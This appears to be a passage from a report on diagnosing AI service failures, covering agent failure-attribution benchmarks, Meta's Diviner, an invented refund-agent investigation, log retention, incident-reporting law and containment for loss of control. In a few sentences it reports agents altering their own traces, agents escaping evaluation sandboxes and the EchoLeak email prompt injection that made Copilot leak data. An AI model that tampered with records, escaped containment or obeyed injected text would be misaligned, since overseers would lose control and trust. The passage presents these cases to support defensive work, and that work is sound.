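The same problem arises when several agents work together inside an AI system. Suppose one agent plans a task, another searches for data, a third does the calculations and a fourth writes the report. The planner writes down the wrong year at step 3. The search agent correctly follows the plan and retrieves the wrong table at step 9, and the calculator produces a wrong total at step 20. The planner's error becomes visible at step 40, when an automatic check rejects the writer's report.

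*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes Who&When, a test that Zhang and colleagues built from failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each failed run, experts marked the responsible agent and the step at which it went wrong, and explained why. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show what current models can do.

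Naming the agent is easier partly because there are fewer choices. In the invented example, a random guess has a 25% chance of naming the right agent and a 2.5% chance of naming the right step out of 40. If every run were like this, the 53.5% score for agents would be about twice as good as guessing, and the 14.2% score for steps almost six times as good. The score for steps is low both because the question is harder and because the diagnosis is weak.

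The scoring is also stricter for steps than for agents. If the planner made the error at step 3, a program that picks any of the planner's ten steps gets the agent right, but one that picks step 4 gets no credit for the step. An engineer reading the log would probably find step 4 almost as useful an answer as step 3.

More fundamentally, the decisive step is hard to identify because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the log contains only the failed run. The planner's mistake is decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed. If the calculator would have made a separate error even with the right table, correcting the year would not have been enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that one trace may support several causal explanations, and warns against blaming the last visible error.

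People also find the task slow. Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which uses longer runs, typically needed 30 to 40 minutes per run. They worked independently and recorded the responsible role, the step and the evidence. When two annotators choose different steps, a diagnosis method can match only one of them. The researchers therefore used 294 runs annotated by more than one person to check how much the scores of six methods depended on whose answer they used.

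*CUADebug* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The diagnosing program can inspect screenshots from before and after each action. It must report the earliest step that caused the failure and propose a correction. Engineers can try the correction and see whether the task then succeeds, which gives better evidence for a diagnosis than agreement with an annotator.

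"Earliest" has a narrower meaning in CUADebug than in the marketplace experiment. The correct answer in CUADebug is the earliest cause of the failure, so an odd but harmless action at step 2 would not count if the fatal mistake came at step 5. A program that picks the first abnormal event without checking its consequences can get both kinds of test wrong.

TRAIL, another test based on agents' traces, measures how well a model finds and classifies the errors in a trace. This suits long tasks better than looking for one decisive step, because an agent may make several mistakes and recover from some of them. However, even a complete list of errors does not show which of them caused the failure.

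### Several faults and lucky answers

Some tests of cloud failure diagnosis include cases with more than one fault. OpenRCA gives no credit to a program that names the wrong number of causes. Gopal and Krishnan told their program whether to look for one cause or two, which removed part of the problem. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers had to diagnose faults without knowing how many there were. OpenRCA's 30-minute periods are also too short to show faults that start weeks apart, as Anthropic's did.

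Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* tested five leading models on 1,079 tasks, requiring them to find every root cause of an incident. At medium difficulty, the best model found all the causes in 25.3% of incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with a vague report such as "users are reporting site issues", the best result was 10%. Traversal benefits commercially if general-purpose models do badly, but the drop with vague reports is plausible because a vague report rules out fewer explanations. The drop is relevant to AI services because their users often send such reports.

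A program may also name the right cause without finding evidence for it. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that many correct answers proved unsupported under OpenRCA 2.0, a later version that also examines the steps between cause and symptom. It cites similar evidence that, depending on the model, between 0.5% and 23.2% of programming agents' runs that passed their tests had reached the solution through a chaotic or unchecked process.

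Correct diagnoses reached by luck are a problem in real incidents because the engineer doesn't already know the cause. The engineer can check valid evidence before restarting a service or undoing an update, but if the program only names a cause, the engineer has to repeat the investigation or trust a program that is often wrong.

### Diviner at Meta

Meta uses a diagnostic agent on failures in the systems that recommend and rank content for its users. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Diviner* that the agent has assisted with several thousand incidents. It identified the exact root cause in 45% of the investigations they could score, and pointed investigators in a useful direction in 60%. It typically produced its first useful hypothesis after seven minutes and a conclusion after about 15.

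Diviner starts from a stored procedure for the type of incident and looks up past incidents with similar symptoms. It treats these as suggestions that current readings must confirm, since the same symptoms can have different causes. For example, rejected requests and crashing programs can come from a software change, a surge of test traffic, incompatible requests or a failure in another service. A lead agent assigns each possible cause to a separate agent, which collects evidence for or against it. The lead agent revises the plan as results arrive.

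The system also records why a query returned nothing. Finding no errors in the right logs for the right period is evidence against an explanation, but a search that times out or lacks permission is no evidence either way. Confusing these two cases is similar to a mistake that crews at Halden made with their radiation monitors.

| Type of cause | Exact cause found | Useful direction |
|---|---|---|
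| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% |
| Traffic and scaling | 42% | 65% |
| Code changes and defects | 40% | 54% |
| Publishing and updating models | 38% | 46% |
| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% |
| Experiments on users | 25% | 36% |

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to missing evidence. An agent diagnosing a failed experiment, for instance, needs to know which users received which version and when. An agent tracing a fault to a newly published model needs records connecting that model to the requests it answered. Better reasoning can't fully make up for missing records.

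These percentages leave out incidents without a reliable reference answer, which may be the hardest. An AI model did the scoring. Two experts independently scored a sample to check it, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the model. Responders supplied the reference answers, and some may have read Diviner's conclusion before reaching their own.

A controlled comparison gives firmer evidence. The researchers had Claude investigate past incidents, both alone and with Diviner's procedures, stored knowledge and controls. With Diviner, the score for finding the exact cause was 11 percentage points higher, at 30%, with a plausible range of 3 to 20 points for the gain. The average investigation took about half as long. The score for useful direction rose by five points, which could be chance. The researchers added all of Diviner's features at once, so the comparison doesn't show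 which ones helped.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that, among teams that had added their own diagnostic procedures, incidents in which responders used Diviner took 52% less time from detection to mitigation. Among teams without such procedures, the reduction was at most about 10%. This fits the marketplace experiment, in which knowledge of particular faults made a large difference. But the comparison was not randomized. The teams that wrote procedures may also have had better monitoring, more staff or easier incidents, and any of these could have shortened the response.

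## How an AI failure could be investigated from its symptoms

At Meta, Diviner seemed to help most in teams that had written down how to diagnose their own faults. Any company that runs an AI service could write a general procedure before a failure happens, and two recent papers cover parts of one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes which records can reveal which kinds of cause. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) explains how to collect evidence before it disappears. The other steps in this table are inferences from the theory, experiments and postmortems in earlier sections.

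| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the records | Ezell and colleagues; Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
| 2. Limit the harm | Nuclear symptom-based procedures; using them for AI is an inference |
| 3. Chart the symptoms by time, model version, platform and user group | Inference from Anthropic's and OpenAI's postmortems |
| 4. List what changed | Ezell and colleagues |
| 5. Write down the rival faults and what each predicts, including what should stay normal | Dehghantanha and Homayoun list possible causes; adding predictions is an inference from the codebook approach |
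| 6. Run the test that best separates the rivals | De Kleer and Williams, for circuits; using it for AI is an inference |
| 7. Check for a second fault | Inference from Anthropic's two postmortems |
| 8. Reproduce the failure, then remove it | Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend replaying incidents; removing the cause as a check is an inference |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold rather than a validated standard, and illustrate it with an invented case.

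### An agent that issues wrong refunds

Another invented case shows how the eight steps fit together. An online shop uses an AI agent, which runs on another company's model, to answer its customers. The agent looks up orders with one tool, pays refunds with another, and reads the returns policy from a document store. It pays about 1,000 refunds a day, and an overnight audit normally finds about ten of them wrong. On Wednesday morning the audit reports 90 wrong refunds for Tuesday, which is above the 5% threshold that sets off an alarm.

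On Monday evening the shop moved half of the agent's conversations to a new version of the model. The staff suspect the new version, and someone suggests switching back immediately.

### Saving the records and limiting the harm

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence about an AI system by how quickly they disappear. The memory of the chips that run the model comes first, because the next request may overwrite it. The context window comes second. It contains everything the model received before it answered, including the system prompt, the customer's messages and any documents, and is usually lost with the request unless someone logs it. Logs and document stores last longer, though staff may change them. The model's weights and training data last longest.

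The shop has access to only some of this evidence. Its staff copy all the logs, prompts, tool answers and policy documents before anyone changes a setting. The provider has the weights and training data, which would be the best evidence of a fault in the model itself, and it may replace the model before anyone examines it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each answer to the exact model version, settings and documents used to produce it. They say the field still lacks such a record.

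Some evidence belongs to neither company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, notes that a web page with hidden instructions may have changed or vanished by the time investigators look for it. An agent that reads outside pages should therefore save copies of them. The copies should be kept where the agent can't edit them, since some of OpenAI's agents altered their own traces in July 2026.

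While one person copies the records, another requires staff to approve every refund. This stops the losses whatever the cause and leaves the faulty configuration in place for study, but approving 1,000 refunds a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours of staff time. If the agent had been sending money to strangers, the staff should have switched it off first, even if that meant losing some evidence.

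### Charting the symptoms

The alarm gives only a total, so the staff sort Tuesday's refunds into groups.

| Group | Refunds | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 500 | 44 | 8.8% |
| New model version | 500 | 46 | 9.2% |
| Website | 600 | 53 | 8.8% |
| App | 400 | 37 | 9.3% |
| Discounted orders | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Full-price orders | 940 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Customers in Germany | 200 | 34 | 17% |
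| Customers elsewhere | 800 | 56 | 7% |

The new model is an unlikely cause, even though the timing fits, because it is hardly worse than the old one. Every refund on a discounted order was for the list price instead of the lower price the customer had paid. Germany stands out too, but discounts don't explain why, because German customers received 12 of the 60 refunds on discounted orders (20%), the same as their share of all refunds.

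An AI service arguably has no stable normal state to compare with, because its models, documents and users all change. Pan and colleagues agree that evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid for the next. The shop avoided much of this problem by comparing two model versions on the same day, with the same mix of customers. Other companies could do this by keeping a small share of their traffic on the old version for a few weeks after each update.

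Pan and colleagues also recommend sequential change detection. One common form looks for a lasting shift instead of a single extreme reading, by adding up how far each day's count exceeds an allowance:

running total = previous total + today's wrong refunds − 20 (but never below zero)

The running total stays at zero when there are about ten wrong refunds a day. But the count had been about 30 a day since the previous Thursday, which was too low to set off the alarm. The total would have grown by ten a day and passed a limit of 35 on Sunday, two days before the count jumped to 90. The allowance still depends on an estimate of the normal count, and staff would need to revise it for an event like a Christmas sale.

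### Changes and rival faults

The staff find three changes from Monday evening: the new model version, an update to the order tool, and a new line in the system prompt telling the agent to refund "the price of the item". They also find a German returns policy that was uploaded on Thursday. Ezell and colleagues recommend a change log for every model version, covering its training data, feedback and learning methods, and the surrounding software. The shop can log its own changes, but it relies on the provider to announce changes to the model.

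The staff then write down what each possible fault would do.

| Possible fault | What it predicts | What should stay normal |
|---|---|---|
| The new model misreads prices | Wrong amounts in conversations with the new version | Conversations with the old version |
| The order tool reports list prices | Discounted orders overpaid by exactly the discount | Full-price orders |
| The new prompt line misleads the agent | Discounted orders overpaid by exactly the discount | Full-price orders and the tool's own answers |
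| The agent reads an outdated policy | Refunds for goods that customers returned too late | The amounts of valid refunds |
| Customers manipulate the agent | Wrong refunds concentrated in a few accounts or in odd messages | Ordinary conversations |
| There is no new fault, only more returns of discounted goods | A different mix of refunds | The share wrong within each group |
| None of these | Unknown | Unknown |

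The last column rules out several explanations. The old model's refunds are wrong too, so the problem can't be that the new model misreads prices. Discounted orders also go wrong more often than before, which a change in the mix of orders alone would not explain.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of causes helps in writing such a table because it doesn't assume an attack. Along with poisoned training data, corrupted documents and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads), it includes a model that works as intended and still does harm.

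The staff would like to know how common each fault is, but public collections of incidents are little help. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events. A generative AI system acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects the kinds of records they collected, many of them research demonstrations, and not the risk of using an agent. The shop's own past incidents would be a better guide if it had recorded enough of them.

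New kinds of fault are a more serious difficulty, as with any codebook. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts about what reports on attacked agents should contain. They warn that some failures arise only from how components interact, even though each works as expected. The "none of these" row allows for such failures.

An unfamiliar fault still causes differences between groups, so the chart can show where the fault is before anyone can name it. If tests rule out every listed fault, the staff can restore last week's configuration in a test copy and put the changes back one at a time, then in pairs. This takes longer than recognising a known pattern, and it won't work if the fault lies in something nobody logged.

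### Finding both faults

Either the updated order tool or the new prompt line would cause the agent to overpay discounted orders by exactly the discount, with either model version. To distinguish between them, the staff look up 20 of the affected orders directly in the tool, without the agent. The tool returns the list price for all 20, whereas its earlier version returned the price paid.

Before they repair the tool, the staff work out how many of the 90 wrong refunds it accounts for. It accounts for 60, and ten would be normal, so about 20 are still unexplained. The staff look again at the 30 wrong refunds on full-price orders. Germany had 22 of these among 188 full-price orders, while all other countries together had eight among 752. Most of the 22 were for goods that customers had sent back after the 30-day limit. The German policy uploaded on Thursday was an old one that allowed 60 days.

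If the staff had fixed only the tool, the alarm would have stopped, which would have seemed to confirm their diagnosis. But about 30 wrong refunds a day would have continued, too few to set off the alarm.

To confirm the diagnosis, the staff build a copy of the service that cannot pay out money and replay 50 of the overpaid conversations. They keep the model, prompt and policy the same and change only the order tool. The agent overpays in all 50 conversations with the updated tool and in none with the earlier version. When they put the updated tool back, the overpayments return. A similar test on late returns from Germany confirms the second fault. The staff then repair both faults in the real service and check that the audit count falls back to about ten.

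Real faults are often hard to reproduce. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a failure may not recur in a replay even if the diagnosis is right, because the replay may depend on random choices, the state of the tools, hidden routing and the provider's updates. If an agent goes wrong in 5% of attempts, there is about an 8% chance that 50 independent replays will all look fine, so investigators of a rare fault need many more runs.

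Outsiders can sometimes reproduce a failure too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports 108 replications of 96 incidents involving AI agents. The researchers prioritized the incidents with the strongest evidence, so these figures don't show what share of all incidents outsiders could reproduce. A replication also shows only that a cause could have produced the harm. A separate set of labels matched the researchers' labels for the root cause in only 55 of 72 incidents. The paper also mentions a Swedish television show whose finished season was deleted, according to a headline, by an AI agent. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

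### Which records reveal which causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups, drawing on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. System factors come from how developers train and build the agent, such as poor feedback data or a badly written system prompt. Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as a vague request, a broken tool or false information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing an action or carrying it out. The term does not imply that a model thinks like a person.

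Both of the shop's faults were contextual, because a tool gave a false price and a document gave an old rule. If the tool had given both prices, clearly labelled, and the agent had picked the wrong one, the incident would also have included an error of understanding. One incident can involve faults from all three groups, and each may need a different repair.

| Records | Causes they can reveal |
|---|---|
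| System design documents, change logs, system prompts and logs from the harness | System factors |
| Users' requests, outside information, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | Contextual factors |
| Reasoning text, answers, actions, times and identifiers | All three |
| The exact model version and settings, with access to the model | All three, mainly by allowing investigators to rerun the incident |

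Ezell and colleagues apply this scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. They could tell from the public notices that Copilot's filters had failed to stop the email and the leak, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Reasoning text might have helped settle this, although such text can leave out what influenced a model.

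The scheme is most useful before an incident, as a list of what to record. Ezell and colleagues did not test whether investigators who use it find the right cause more often. They also acknowledge that the scheme may miss causes specific to one field, such as medicine or finance.

### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues advise developers to store the complete inputs and outputs of every component for a set period, and to extend that period if an investigation begins. They suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions. When they checked in May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they normally stored no data. These terms may have changed since.

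A 30-day limit is much longer than the 4.2 days it took on average to detect the silent failures in Paul and Nandy's collection. But in 2026, almost seven weeks passed between the first harmful change to Claude Code and Anthropic's last repair. In a case like that, investigators could lose the earliest conversations, which show when the trouble began, unless someone extended the limit in time.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which details of tool calls or changes to an agent's memory the logs must contain. An attacker who corrupts that memory slowly may also go unnoticed for longer than six months.

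Keeping logs longer creates a privacy risk because they contain what people told the service. Removing names only partly solves this problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or combined. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might deliberately cause an incident so that confidential information ends up in the report.

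Their answer is to separate what a company records from what it discloses. A public report can use broad categories, while a court or an investigator may need more detail. A company can also separate records by sensitivity. It could keep dates, versions, tool names and error codes for a year but delete conversations after a month, and suspend all deletion when a serious symptom appears. This compromise is an inference that none of these papers tests. The shop's chart used only order details and settings, and the staff needed conversations mainly for the replay. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers needed conversations much earlier in their investigation because the symptoms were vaguer.

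### What companies must report

The EU and two US states have written rules on reporting AI incidents, but the rules cover only certain companies and kinds of harm. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the text of the AI Act's rule. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the others.

| Rule | Who reports | Time limit |
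|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, other limits for other harms |
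| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | 72 hours |

The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

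Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the EU brought in an amendment that postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their old dates, so Pustozerova and colleagues still give August 2026 for Article 73.

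The logging rules are among the postponed duties. On this reading, a provider may have to report a serious incident before the law requires it to keep the logs that would explain the incident. It is also unclear how much effect the reporting duty can have in practice before the other rules for high-risk systems apply.

Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, which reduces the pressure to settle on the first explanation. The provider must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

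Probably none of these rules would apply to the shop. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, the wrong refunds injured nobody, and the shop does not develop frontier models. The rules would not clearly have covered Anthropic's degraded answers either. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 requires actual harm, so a weakness like EchoLeak falls outside it unless it leads to a listed kind of harm. They point to European aviation, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and avoids punishing people who report. A similar system for AI could collect reports of the minor failures and near misses that the current rules leave out.

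### Holding actions before the cause is known

Nuclear crews maintain a few critical safety functions while they look for a fault, and a company running an AI agent could do the same. This list is inferred from nuclear procedures and published AI incidents.

| Function to protect | Symptom that starts the action | Holding action |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | The agent uses a system outside its task or makes far more payments than usual | Make its access read-only or require human approval |
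| Data confidentiality | Personal data or passwords go to an unfamiliar address | Cut outside connections and replace the passwords |
| Ability to roll back | The agent deletes data, or nobody can confirm that a backup works | Block deletions and freeze updates |
| Reliable records | Logs stop, or a trace disagrees with a network log | Copy the remaining records elsewhere and pause the agent |
| Ability to stop the agent | The agent continues after an order to stop | Withdraw its passwords and servers from outside |

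Staff can take each of these actions without knowing whether the cause is a bug, an attack or a hidden goal. This works only if they set the limits outside the agent. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. They also want independent checks on its actions that it cannot waive.

A rule of this kind might have helped OpenAI in 2026. If OpenAI had required staff to pause any evaluation whose agents left their closed environment, the escapes one team noticed in late May would have been enough to require a pause, even before anyone worked out what the agents were doing. This is easy to see in hindsight, and a pause would have helped only if the engineers had then closed every way out.

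One severe alarm can justify a holding action, such as a pause, even if it can't support a diagnosis, so a broad investigation doesn't have to delay the response. Suppose a pause costs €1,000 and prevents a loss of €20,000 if the fault is real. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a real fault is above 5%, so an alarm that is right only 15% of the time is enough to justify it. The calculation changes if the service is vital, such as one that handles emergency calls, or if frequent pauses lead staff to ignore the alarm.

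Planners face a similar choice on a much larger scale when they prepare for loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers set rules for escalation, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

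In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock market trading, for accidental loss of control, such as many agents competing for resources too fast for people to intervene. For a system that deliberately resists control, he recommends steps that people authorise one by one, starting with closer monitoring and isolation and possibly ending with shutting down power supplies. He argues that the response should still work when detection is poor, which is close to the reasoning behind symptom-based procedures.

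To choose between the two responses, however, responders would have to judge whether the system was resisting on purpose, and researchers needed thousands of runs to study that question in a simple test with maths problems. It would be safer to begin with the same steps in both cases, such as isolating the system and withdrawing its permissions, and to consider its motive later. Gruetzemacher also advises removing the threat before relaxing containment, so the shop would keep requiring staff approval for refunds until it had repaired both faults.

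Gruetzemacher's framework is conceptual, and it deliberately leaves out how to detect an incident and verify that it is real. The five functions in the table have not been tested as a set either. Individual actions have better support, because engineers of ordinary software routinely revoke passwords and restore earlier versions. It is still uncertain whether a short, fixed list would protect an AI service against faults that nobody had foreseen.

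Researchers could test this much as Halden tested its crews. They could give teams a simulated AI service with a hidden fault and randomly assign half of the teams to use the list. They could measure the harm done before each team found the cause, to see whether the list protects users, and separately record whether the team named the right fault, to see whether the list improves diagnosis. The trial should also include false alarms, so that a team can't score well just by pausing the service at every symptom.
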